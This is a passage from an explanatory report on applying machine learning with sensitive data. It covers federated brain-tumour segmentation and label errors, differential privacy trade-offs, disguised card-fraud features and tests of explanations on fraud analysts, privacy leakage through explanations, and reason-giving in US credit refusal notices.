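If the bright area is a ball with a radius of 15 mm, the model's outline has a Dice score of 0.83 against North's and 0.61 against South's. South may score lower even though it is the hospital following the protocol, because North may have enough patients to pull the model towards its own habit. From the scores alone, whoever runs the server can't distinguish this from careless labels or an unusual scanner at South. A neuroradiologist would have to look at scans from both hospitals to find out.

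Changing the averaging formula doesn't settle which hospital is right either. Zenk, Baid and colleagues report on a competition that used brain tumour data from many hospitals in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025). Some entrants gave less weight to hospitals whose models were far from the average. In the example, this would move the edge closer to North's 2 mm, whichever hospital was right.

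A real network has millions of weights and could go wrong in a way that is harder to spot. If the two hospitals' scanners produce slightly different images, the network may learn to recognise the scanner and copy that hospital's habit. Both hospitals would then report good scores, but at a third hospital the network would copy the habit of whichever one had the more similar scanner.

### Finding label errors from outside

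The central team in the federated study could not open the images, so each of the 55 sites needed its own qualified annotators, trained in the same protocol. The team had to infer the quality of the annotations from scores. With pooled scans, a small panel of neuroradiologists could have relabelled the doubtful cases.

The tumour outlines at Site 48, which had 46 patients, were wrong. The model's scores there were erratic and well below average, but the team noticed only afterwards, because during training they could detect only errors large enough to lower the overall score. A small sample the site had shared contained similar errors, so confirming the problem depended on someone outside the hospital seeing some of its data. Pati and colleagues think the site was too small to harm the model, but they do not know how much better the model would have been without those outlines.

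Zenk and colleagues could measure the problem because 16 institutions were able to share their test scans with the organisers after the competition. One organiser reviewed 1,201 patients' scans and found major annotation errors in 125 (10.4%). Some outlines were empty or extremely noisy, and others were badly drawn. In 43 cases annotators had marked blood as enhancing tumour, since both look bright on the scan taken after the dye. Checking the scan taken before the dye reveals the error, because blood is already bright there. In another 46 cases the core may have included tissue that does not take up the dye, but the organisers did not count these as errors because the protocol allows for such differences.

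Software can narrow the search for outlining errors. When the organisers ranked the cases by how well a strong model agreed with the human outline, the lowest fifth contained 54% of the major errors. A site could therefore find about half of its major errors by rereading 20% of its scans. The errors it missed would tend to be ones that the model also makes.

Label errors do not always spoil a model. Pati and colleagues cite a 2020 study that trained a network on 641 patients from eight sites. Twenty neuroradiologists, not knowing which outlines were which, rated the network's higher on average than those of the trained operators who had made its labels. Careless errors in different directions tend to cancel out over hundreds of patients, but labelling habits shared by a whole hospital do not, nor do mistakes shared by everyone who started from the same software.

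### Differential privacy

Patient information can leak even when the scans stay in the hospital, because training on particular patients changes the model's weights, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct information about those patients from the changes. Pati and colleagues encrypted the traffic and averaged the updates on secure hardware, so that the server's operator could not inspect any one hospital's update. They considered this enough for a network of sites that trusted one another. These measures do not limit what someone might extract from the finished model, which the team published.

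Differential privacy does limit this. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, give the standard definition. A training procedure *M* has the property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and for any set *O* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one patient's record can make any result at most *e<sup>ε</sup>* times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. Researchers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

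An insurer might want to know whether a man's scan was in the training data, because its presence would reveal that he has a brain tumour. If we ignore δ, the inequality limits how sure the insurer can become by studying the model.

| Epsilon | Largest ratio (*e<sup>ε</sup>*) | Insurer starts at 50% | Insurer starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |
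| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

These are worst cases, and real attackers usually learn much less. But at an epsilon of 10, the formal guarantee allows the insurer to go from knowing almost nothing to being almost certain. Any protection at that level comes mostly from how hard the attack is to carry out, which has to be tested separately.

Training achieves the guarantee by clipping and adding noise. For each patient in a batch of *B*, the program computes the gradient *g<sub>i</sub>*, the change to the weights that this patient's scan calls for. It then applies two steps:

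$$\tilde{g}_i = g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right), \qquad \hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \tilde{g}_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

The first step, clipping, shrinks any gradient longer than a limit *C*. The second adds random noise, in proportion to *C*, to the batch total before averaging. If *C* is 1, a patient with a typical tumour might have a gradient of length 0.8, which clipping leaves unchanged. A seven-year-old, the youngest age in the brain tumour study, might have a gradient of length 5 because the model has seen almost no children. Clipping reduces it to 1, so the child's scan loses four-fifths of its influence. Clipping therefore most reduces the influence of the scans the model could learn most from.

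Each training step uses up some of the privacy allowance. Software keeps a running total and stops training when it reaches the chosen limit, epsilon. The guarantee covers whatever the developers count as one record, which in imaging is often one image. A patient with five images in the data may have a weaker guarantee, of five times epsilon. People with brain tumours have repeated scans, so a statistician who sets epsilon needs a clinician to explain how the records arose.

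### Who loses accuracy

Epsilon has no obvious correct value, and the performance lost at a given epsilon varies widely between tasks. The first two rows of the next table come from *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026), which used 591,884 chest X-rays from five collections. The other rows come from the review of 74 studies by Mohammadi and colleagues. Several researchers worked on both papers.

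| Task | No privacy | Epsilon 8 to 10 | Stricter epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, after pretraining on labelled chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 (at most 1) |
| Chest X-rays, after pretraining on everyday photographs (AUC) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.67 (at most 1) |
| Abdominal CT (AUC) | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.92 (0.5) |
| Brain MRI (accuracy) | 90.1% | 90% | 81.6% (1) |
| Skin lesions (accuracy) | 69% | 61% | 43% (3) |

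Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models usually remain clinically acceptable at an epsilon of about 10 and often lose a lot of accuracy near 1, especially with small or varied datasets. Models did badly on skin images even at 10.

*Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) reports the same pattern for chest X-rays, where the starting model mattered more than epsilon. A network pretrained on everyday photographs fell from an AUC of 0.888 to 0.766 at an epsilon of 8.6 and to 0.745 at 1.0. A network pretrained on chest X-rays still reached 0.839 at an epsilon of 0.7. Relaxing epsilon from 1.0 to 8.6 for the first network would give up most of the formal privacy protection to gain about 0.02 in AUC.

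But the best starting model had been trained on 153,255 labelled chest X-rays from real patients, without privacy protection. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues protected those patients too, with an epsilon of about 7.9, the average AUC at the strictest setting dropped from 0.82 to 0.77. Some published results at a strict epsilon therefore depend on treating another group of patients' data as public.

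An AUC gives a clinician little help in deciding whether the loss is acceptable, but the same study also reports error rates. With the best starting model and an epsilon of at most 1, the share of findings that the model caught fell from 81.0% to 77.9%, and the share of clear X-rays that it correctly passed fell from 78.1% to 72.1%. That is about 31 more missed findings for every 1,000 present and 60 more false alarms for every 1,000 clear X-rays. A radiologist can judge whether this is tolerable, and the answer will probably differ between a suspected collapsed lung and an enlarged heart. The privacy that patients gain in return depends on whether the hospitals publish the model or keep it among themselves, and a statistician can assess it.

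The loss is also uneven. For all the pretrained networks, accuracy under strict privacy was lowest in patients aged 70 or over. Choosing the model with the smallest gap between age groups would not solve this, because the smallest gap, 3.6 points, belonged to a network trained from scratch that was close to guessing for everyone. The network pretrained on photographs had a slightly narrower age gap with privacy than without it, but accuracy in its worst-served group fell by 17.7 points. The choice of model should also depend on where it will be used, since poor accuracy in people over 70 matters little for screening job applicants but a great deal on a geriatric ward. Of the 74 studies in the review, only five explicitly examined how privacy affected different groups of patients.

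Buyers face a related difficulty, because "differentially private" can describe a model with an epsilon of 0.5 or of 50. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST's announcement gave the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. The guidelines arrange the points to check in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe common hazards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted guidelines for evaluating differential privacy*. They are meant for policy makers and business owners as well as engineers, so a hospital manager could use them to question a vendor, but not to decide how many missed findings to accept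 in return for a given epsilon.

Such a check would need δ, the clipping limit and the method of adding up the privacy loss, but Mohammadi and colleagues found that many studies omit at least one of these, especially in federated learning. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review of eye care, recommends that researchers report the privacy budget together with the resulting loss of accuracy, and not assume that the technique is clinically neutral.

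### From trial networks to hospital use

Few federated projects have reached patient care. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, cite a review of 612 healthcare studies in which 5.2%, or about 32, involved a real clinical application. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (2026) puts the share reporting real-world clinical deployment at 13%. The reviews covered different studies and may have counted differently. "Deployment" in this field often means that researchers trained a model over a live hospital network, not that doctors used the result. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, for example, describes a system that trains models on tissue images at German clinical sites, behind their firewalls. This is an engineering advance, but it comes before any use in diagnosis.

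Most reported obstacles concern staff time. When Zenk and colleagues sent 41 finished models to 32 institutions for testing, running them all on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor. Setting up the software took several weeks, mainly because the organisers had to diagnose each site's faults by email and video call. Each site needs a technical lead available for this, as well as the radiologist who corrects the outlines. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* adds that someone must have the authority to start training, approve model updates and respond when security or performance fails.

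Peltonen and Chomutare base their commentary on their experience of one three-year project, which linked nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries to train language models on clinical notes. They report that work one engineer could do in a central system needed coordinated teams at several sites, and they argue that most of the budget has to go on coordination, governance and explaining one profession to another. When a data scientist said "differential privacy", a clinician thought of patient confidentiality and a lawyer thought of an article in the EU's data protection law. "Data quality" also had no shared meaning. For the same reason, one hospital may call a tumour outline good when another would redraw it.

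They recommend people with mixed training who can translate between the professions, whom finance firms in the Cambridge survey also seemed to lack. They also propose letting institutions join at different levels, so that a hospital missing some kinds of expertise can contribute what it has while better-staffed partners help with the rest. *Navigating real-world challenges*, a 2025 pathology case study, lists spreading the annotation work across sites as an advantage of federated learning. That is true only where each site has a specialist with time to spare. A hospital without a neuroradiologist could use a partner's, but only if the rules let that person see its scans, and rules against such access are a common reason for using federated learning.

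## Explaining card fraud alerts when the data are disguised

Even with federated learning, researchers outside a bank need some transactions to study. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *creditcard*, released data on 284,807 purchases that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, including 492 frauds. The data came from a project between the payment company Worldline and the Université Libre de Bruxelles. For confidentiality, the researchers replaced the original features with 28 unnamed numbers per purchase, V1 to V28, and published these with the amount and the time. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) calls this the most widely used dataset in the field, so many researchers who build explainable fraud models work with inputs they cannot identify.

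### How the disguise works

The 28 numbers come from principal component analysis, a standard way of rewriting correlated columns as uncorrelated ones. Analysts usually begin by putting the features on a common scale. Each new column, or component, is then a weighted sum of all the features:

$$V_k = \sum_j w_{kj} z_j, \qquad z_j = \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the value of feature *j*, *μ<sub>j</sub>* is its average, *σ<sub>j</sub>* is its standard deviation and *w<sub>kj</sub>* is its weight in component *k*. The method picks weights that make V1 vary as much as possible across purchases. V2 and each later component vary as much as possible while staying uncorrelated with the components before them.

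Suppose a bank records only two features for each card: the number of purchases that day (average 3, standard deviation 2) and the number of different shops where they were made (average 2, standard deviation 1). Each feature is rescaled to the number of standard deviations from its average, giving z₁ for purchases and z₂ for shops. Because the two tend to rise together, the principal components are V1 = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and V2 = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. If a thief makes nine purchases at one shop, z₁ is 3 and z₂ is −1, so V1 is 1.41 and V2 is −2.83.

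| Purchases that day | Different shops | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.41 | −2.83 |
| 11 | 2 | 2.83 | −2.83 |
| 13 | 3 | 4.24 | −2.83 |

The last three rows describe different behaviour but have the same V2. Anyone with both components could recover the original values exactly if they also had the weights, averages and standard deviations, so the disguise depends on the project keeping these secret. In the real data, each component may mix dozens of features.

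### An alert without names

Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, used this dataset to train the same type of model that Caruana and colleagues had used for pneumonia. It performed well, catching 76% of the frauds, and about 92% of the purchases it flagged were frauds. It scored one fraud at 92.7%, mainly because of V14, at −3.46.

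A fraud analyst can do nothing with an explanation that component 14 was low. If the reason were "nine purchases today, all at one shop", the analyst could check whether the shop was an office canteen or a seller of gift cards, and could ask the cardholder about it. The fraud model has the same readable form as the pneumonia model, but its features have no readable meaning. If the hospital records had called asthma "V14", the researchers would still have seen that it lowered the predicted risk of death, but no physician would have found that odd. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) make the general point that even a simple regression can be impossible to understand if its features are impossible to understand.

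Disguising the data also prevents experts from contributing at an earlier stage. *Challenges and Complexities in Machine Learning based Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) notes that it rules out feature engineering, the work of building new inputs from old ones. Thieves often test a stolen card with a tiny purchase before a large one. An analyst who knows this cannot turn it into a feature here, because the file doesn't show which purchases came from the same card.

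A newer public dataset, from the payment company Vesta, has 433 features, many with names like "id-1". *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues, 2021) uses only 24 of them, chosen mainly because they had some description. *Financial Fraud Detection Using Explainable AI and Stacking Ensemble Methods* (2025) acknowledges that many features have unclear meanings and ranks them by influence with SHAP, a common post-hoc method. Such a ranking helps a developer choose inputs, but it doesn't explain to an analyst why a payment should be blocked.

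SHAP divides a score among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over the orders in which the features could be added. Suppose a typical purchase scores 10. Adding an unusual country raises the score to 30, adding an unusual hour raises it to 20, and adding both raises it to 60. The country adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 30. The hour's share is 20, and the two shares add up to the full rise of 50.

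The explanation of a fraud alert can depend on which transactions the flagged one is compared with. Psychoula and colleagues note that an all-black image can serve as the reference point for pictures, but fraud detection has no obvious equivalent. When they changed the reference from normal transactions to frauds, the explanations of some models changed too. Someone who knows the business has to decide which comparison makes sense.

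Explanations can still be confusing when the features have names. *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a sick-leave insurance project in which five fraud experts mistook the explanations for statements about causes. The project team had also filled in missing values with numbers like 9999, which led to conditions such as a sick leave shorter than 50 years.

### Explanations tested on working analysts

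Two experiments tested explanations on professional fraud analysts, using a live system with named features. For *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with an online retailer and three analysts, who reviewed purchases that the retailer's model could not confidently classify. The researchers, several of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, translated the feature names into plain language and converted units, such as seconds to days. Each explanation listed the six features that had changed the score most, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it.

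Together, the analysts judged 200 purchases from the transaction details alone and 200 with the model's score added. They then judged 900 with the score and an explanation, 300 each with LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). The researchers chose the sample so that half the purchases were fraudulent.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test with the same analysts and retailer under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, used 500 purchases per condition, and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

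The researchers judged decisions mainly by "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue lost through mistakes. Using transaction data and the analysts' advice, they estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the retailer $300, while blocking a genuine one costs about $80. A genuine customer making a $100 purchase is worth $400, including future purchases.

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Regret, 2022 |
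|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| Score and random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
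| Score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In 2021, the score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to no better than chance, and the explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. In 2022, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down without detectably improving their decisions, and fake explanations did about as well as real ones.

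The fraud rate probably accounts for much of the difference. The 2021 error rates imply that the analysts approved about three-quarters or more of the purchases in every condition. That is sensible when 15% of purchases are frauds, but when half are, an analyst who does this can't be right much more than three-quarters of the time. Accuracy is a poor measure at the real fraud rate too, since approving everything would be 85% accurate, better than any condition in the 2022 test. Measured by regret, approving everything would lose about 13% if all purchases were the same size, so the analysts' decisions were useful in a way that accuracy did not measure.

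Most of the time saved in 2022 came from analysts deciding more cases themselves. The researchers counted ten minutes for every case passed to a senior analyst, and the share of such cases fell from 5.9% to 2.2% when analysts had the score. That accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase.

As in the melanoma study, explanations raised confidence more than performance. The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and of 27% to 36% with real explanations. They rated the information much lower when the explanations were fake, but they did not pass on more cases or decide detectably worse. In interviews, one analyst said they ignored explanations that didn't make sense, while another checked them carefully against the data. The methods also gave different reasons for the same score. In the 2021 test, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared on average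 only one or two of their six features.

### What three analysts can establish

The three analysts were the only ones available at the partner organisation, so Amarasinghe and colleagues could not divide people into groups and randomised the purchases instead. This gives fair evidence of how these three people responded, but not of how a beginner or an analyst at another company would. The conditions also ran in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the fake ones last, so the analysts may have become better at ignoring explanations by the end.

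The results don't rule out harm either. At a 15% fraud rate, each condition had only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone, 38% to 41% with real explanations and 30% with irrelevant ones. With so few frauds, a gap of up to about 13 points could easily arise by chance, so the researchers found no significant difference, although a drop of ten points would matter to a retailer.

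The test was limited more by the number of analysts than by their hours. The 3,500 decisions took roughly 45 to 60 hours in total, about as much time as one lung physiologist gave to PUFF. The retailer's project had only three analysts to recruit, so a larger test would have to run at several companies, each with its own analysts and purchases. It should also last longer, because the analysts said that they normally get regular feedback on their mistakes and could have learned from it.

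### Labels for money laundering

Banks get labels for card fraud when customers dispute charges, but a money launderer wants the payment to go through, so nobody disputes it. A bank that finds a pattern suspicious files a report with the authorities, in the United States generally within 30 days. An investigation may take years and end without a prosecution, and the bank often never learns the result. Banks therefore tend to label cases by whether an analyst filed a report, and a model trained on these labels learns to copy past analysts, including what they tend to miss.

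Few people are allowed to see even these labels. US law forbids a bank from telling customers that it has reported them, and regulators' rules bar it from telling most outsiders that a report exists. In Britain, tipping off a customer can be a crime. A university researcher or an expert at another bank may know a lot about money laundering but have no lawful way to check the labels.

Bitcoin is a partial exception because its transactions are public. In 2019 Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, released data on about 204,000 of them, labelling 2% illicit and 21% lawful and leaving the rest unlabelled. But it withheld the meaning of many features for commercial reasons, so its dataset has the same weakness as the European card data.

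Synthetic data avoid the confidentiality problem. In 2023 IBM researchers published transactions from a simulated economy in which invented people and companies trade and some of them launder money. Every label is correct, even when a scheme passes through several banks, because the simulator created the scheme. But a model trained on these data can learn only the schemes the simulator's designers thought of, so the dataset still depends on experts in laundering. The same year, Danish researchers worked with the bank Spar Nord to generate 20,000 alerts and some 16 million transactions that imitate real ones. Those data are closer to a bank's experience, but the label is again the bank's own decision to report.

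Joint projects aim to show analysts more of each scheme. The first test of Project Aurora, in 2023, also used synthetic data. The Bank for International Settlements reported that monitoring across banks and borders found up to three times as much laundering as banks working alone, with up to 80% fewer false alarms. How far this holds for real payments depends on how well the simulation matched them. Singapore's regulator and six large banks went further in April 2024 by opening a platform on which the banks can share information about customers who show several warning signs. The obstacle had been legal permission rather than a shortage of analysts, so the platform required a change in the law.

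### Explanations that reveal the data

Disguising features protects customers but makes fraud alerts harder to explain. Explanations can also reveal customers' private information, even when the bank keeps its training data to itself. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies of these risks and ways to reduce them, from 2019 to 2024.

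Researchers have shown that explanations can help an outsider work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the model was trained on suspected launderers, that alone could be damaging. Explanations can also help someone infer hidden details, such as a person's age, or build a copy of the model that a fraudster could practise on. The review found no study that used explanations to infer overall properties of the training data, such as the proportion of men and women, although researchers have done this by other means.

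Explanations can leak private information even without an attacker. An explanation may show a customer's salary to an employee who has no reason to know it, or show the length of a credit history, which reveals the person's approximate age. Explanations that present real past cases expose other people's records directly. In the imaging studies, showing similar past cases was among the designs that best reduced over-reliance on AI, so one of the more useful kinds of explanation is also one of the riskiest for privacy.

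Each protection in the review has a drawback. Differential privacy can make explanations less faithful to the model, sometimes especially for minority groups. K-anonymity, which hospitals use, groups similar records and works well only where the data contain many similar people. Encryption makes it harder for developers to inspect data and correct errors. Federated learning does not stop the finished model's explanations from leaking private information.

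In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic training data, differentially private training, and noise added to the explanations protect against the inference of sensitive details. They report that the best case cut the risk by 49% while preserving the model's usefulness and the quality of the explanations.

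Gul and Homayounvala (2026), in *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, measured the leak for a fraud model trained on the Vesta data. A second program used the SHAP explanations to predict whether each transaction had been in the training set, and was right 61.67% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. This result is closer to a worst case than to what a typical bank would face, because the researchers deliberately let the model memorise its training data and gave the second program known examples to learn from.

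Their proposed protection adds noise to the model's explanations and leaves the model unchanged. It caps the length of each list of 40 contributions (the square root of the sum of their squares) at 0.8, then adds noise for an epsilon of 1.2. If the noise follows the formula they describe, its average size is about 0.67 per feature, while 40 equal contributions under the cap could be at most about 0.13 each. An analyst would then see a ranking close to the random lists in the 2022 experiment.

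The privacy claim also looks too strong. This type of noise has to be scaled to the total change across all 40 features, not to the Euclidean length of the list. Forty contributions of 0.13 add up to about 5, so reversing all their signs would be a total change of about 10. Dividing that by 0.67 gives an epsilon of about 15 for a single explanation, a far weaker guarantee than 1.2. *SoK* (2026), a review of such attacks, aims to stop developers from claiming more for a defence than its guarantee covers. A fraud analyst could notice that the noisy explanations make no sense, but it takes a privacy specialist to notice that the epsilon is wrong.

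A simpler measure is to limit who sees an explanation. A bank's own analysts can usually open the customer's file, so showing them explanations adds little risk. The risk is greater when explanations go to a software vendor, a partner bank or the public. The 2025 scoping review recommends giving each person only the explanations their task requires, and having developers investigate errors with synthetic cases. Under that rule, an outside fraud expert asked to judge a bank's explanations might see only invented customers.

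## Giving borrowers the reasons for a credit refusal

A bank can keep its explanations of fraud alerts internal, but US law requires it to tell applicants why it refused them a loan. This requirement has been part of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, since 1976. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, the lender must send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either list the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The lender must also send a notice when it cuts an existing credit line or refuses to raise one.

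According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender may not simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the rule, publishes the official interpretation. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a main reason, even one that looks odd to the applicant, such as the age of a car. The comment also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

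Under the interpretation, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give the reason as "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Lenders usually choose from a list of reason codes, which are short standard statements of why an application failed or scored low.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the duty to give reasons to two aims. Lawmakers expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. They also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so that they could improve or correct a mistake in their records. A notice that lists reasons the model did not use serves neither aim.

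### The withdrawn circulars

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to machine learning. Lenders had to give specific and accurate reasons however complex their algorithms were, and they could not use a model if they could not give such reasons for its decisions. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) dealt with the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms, which dates from a time when lenders looked mainly at income, debts and repayment. If a model refused someone because of their profession, for example, ticking "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law. The Financial Brand's *Banks* quotes Rohit Chopra, the bureau's director at the time, as saying there is "no special exemption for artificial intelligence."

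CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the bureau withdrew 67 documents that day and described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The bureau has since changed Regulation B itself, through a rule that came out on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that put a protected group at a disadvantage. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

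Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the 2026 rule left the notice requirements and the ban on intentional discrimination in place, and that the official interpretation still applies. A lender using a neural network must therefore still give applicants accurate reasons for a refusal, as it had to in 2022, but it no longer has the bureau's explanation of what that means for a complex model.

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The campaign group Better Markets says this framework ignores the fair-lending risk when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's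 *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

### One applicant on a scorecard

Choosing the main reasons for a refusal takes more judgement than one would expect from the rules, even when the score can be added up by hand. In an invented example, a woman applies for a loan from a bank whose scorecard has four features and a pass mark of 160.

| Feature | Her record | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
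|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of card limits used | 85% | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Missed payments | One, eight months ago | 30 | 40 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Age of oldest account | 2 years | 25 | 40 | 15 | 45 | 20 |
| Credit applications in six months | 4 | 35 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| Total | | 110 | 165 | 55 | 205 | 95 |

The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to rank reasons. A lender can find the features on which the applicant scored furthest below people who barely passed, or those on which she scored furthest below all applicants. If the bank lists two reasons, they are her card use and the age of her oldest account under the first method, and her missed payment and card use under the second.

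Her missed payment ranks third when she is compared with people who just pass, because many of them have also missed a payment, and first in the other comparison. Both notices would be lawful, but she would probably react to them differently, since she can only wait for her account to age.

### The same applicant and a machine-learned score

Now suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a model built from many decision trees, which estimates the log-odds of default. The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 10%. Her log-odds are −0.5, a risk of 38%. The bank compares her with a typical applicant who narrowly passed, who uses 40% of her card limits, has missed no payments, has a 12-year-old account and has made one application. That applicant's log-odds are −2.3, a risk of 9%, so the bank has to explain a gap of 1.8 in log-odds.

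In this model, the missed payment adds 0.5 and the recent applications add 0.4, whatever else is in the record. Heavy card use adds 0.5 on its own but 0.9 in someone with a short credit history, which adds nothing on its own. The bank divides the gap with Shapley attribution, the method SHAP applies to fraud alerts. It starts from the passing applicant and averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors can be introduced. Card use adds 0.5 in the half of those orders where it comes before history and 0.9 in the other half, so its share is 0.7. History adds 0 when it comes before card use and 0.4 when it comes after, so its share is 0.2. The four shares add up to 1.8.

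The bank then adds a fifth feature, the share of the limit used on her fullest card. It is strongly correlated with overall card use, and the retrained model relies on both equally.

| Feature | Share with four features | Share after adding the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Card use, all cards | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Card use, fullest card | not included | 0.35 |
| Missed payment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Credit applications | 0.40 | 0.40 |
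| Age of oldest account | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The borrower's predicted risk is still 38%, but a notice that gives two reasons now lists the missed payment and her credit applications, instead of card use and the missed payment. Card use, her biggest problem, has dropped out because the bank measured it twice.

The usual remedy is to treat related features as one. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, put a borrower's card balance, limit and utilisation (balance divided by limit) in a single block, because changing one without the others would produce a record no applicant could have. Grouping the two card features would restore the 0.7. But someone has to decide which features belong together, and a block is harder to explain. If the reason given is "card borrowing", the borrower can't tell whether her balance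 is too high or her limit too low, and she can pay down a balance but only a lender can raise a limit. A credit specialist would examine the individual features in the block before wording the reason.

Addressing the reasons in the notice would not be enough for approval either. If she reduced her card use to 40% and the missed payment dropped off her record, her risk would be 13%, and the bank would refuse her again.

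### Which comparison, and which ranking

Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit records, for which they knew the true risk, to measure how much the choice of comparison group affects the reasons given for a refusal. They explained each refusal twice, first by comparing the applicant with 50 random people who had been narrowly approved, then with the 50 narrowly approved people whom the model treated most like the applicant. The main reason differed between the two explanations for 32% of refused applicants.

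In the most striking case, the applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of a large card limit. Compared with the random group, delinquency accounted for 1.87 of the gap in log-odds, and the contribution from card borrowing was slightly negative. Everyone in the similar group had also missed payments, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. Compared with that group, card borrowing accounted for 1.14 and delinquency for 0.61. The two researchers picked this case because the change was so large, so it is not typical.

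The model's errors mattered much less. Replacing the trained model with the true formula, while keeping the comparison group the same, left the leading reason unchanged for 93% of applicants. A bank could therefore spend a great deal on a more accurate model and still have its notices depend mostly on the comparison group someone chose when setting up the explanation software. Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing applicants with people close to the pass mark, since a notice should state what kept the applicant from qualifying. Their argument supports the first of the regulation's two methods but does not settle which just-passing applicants to use.

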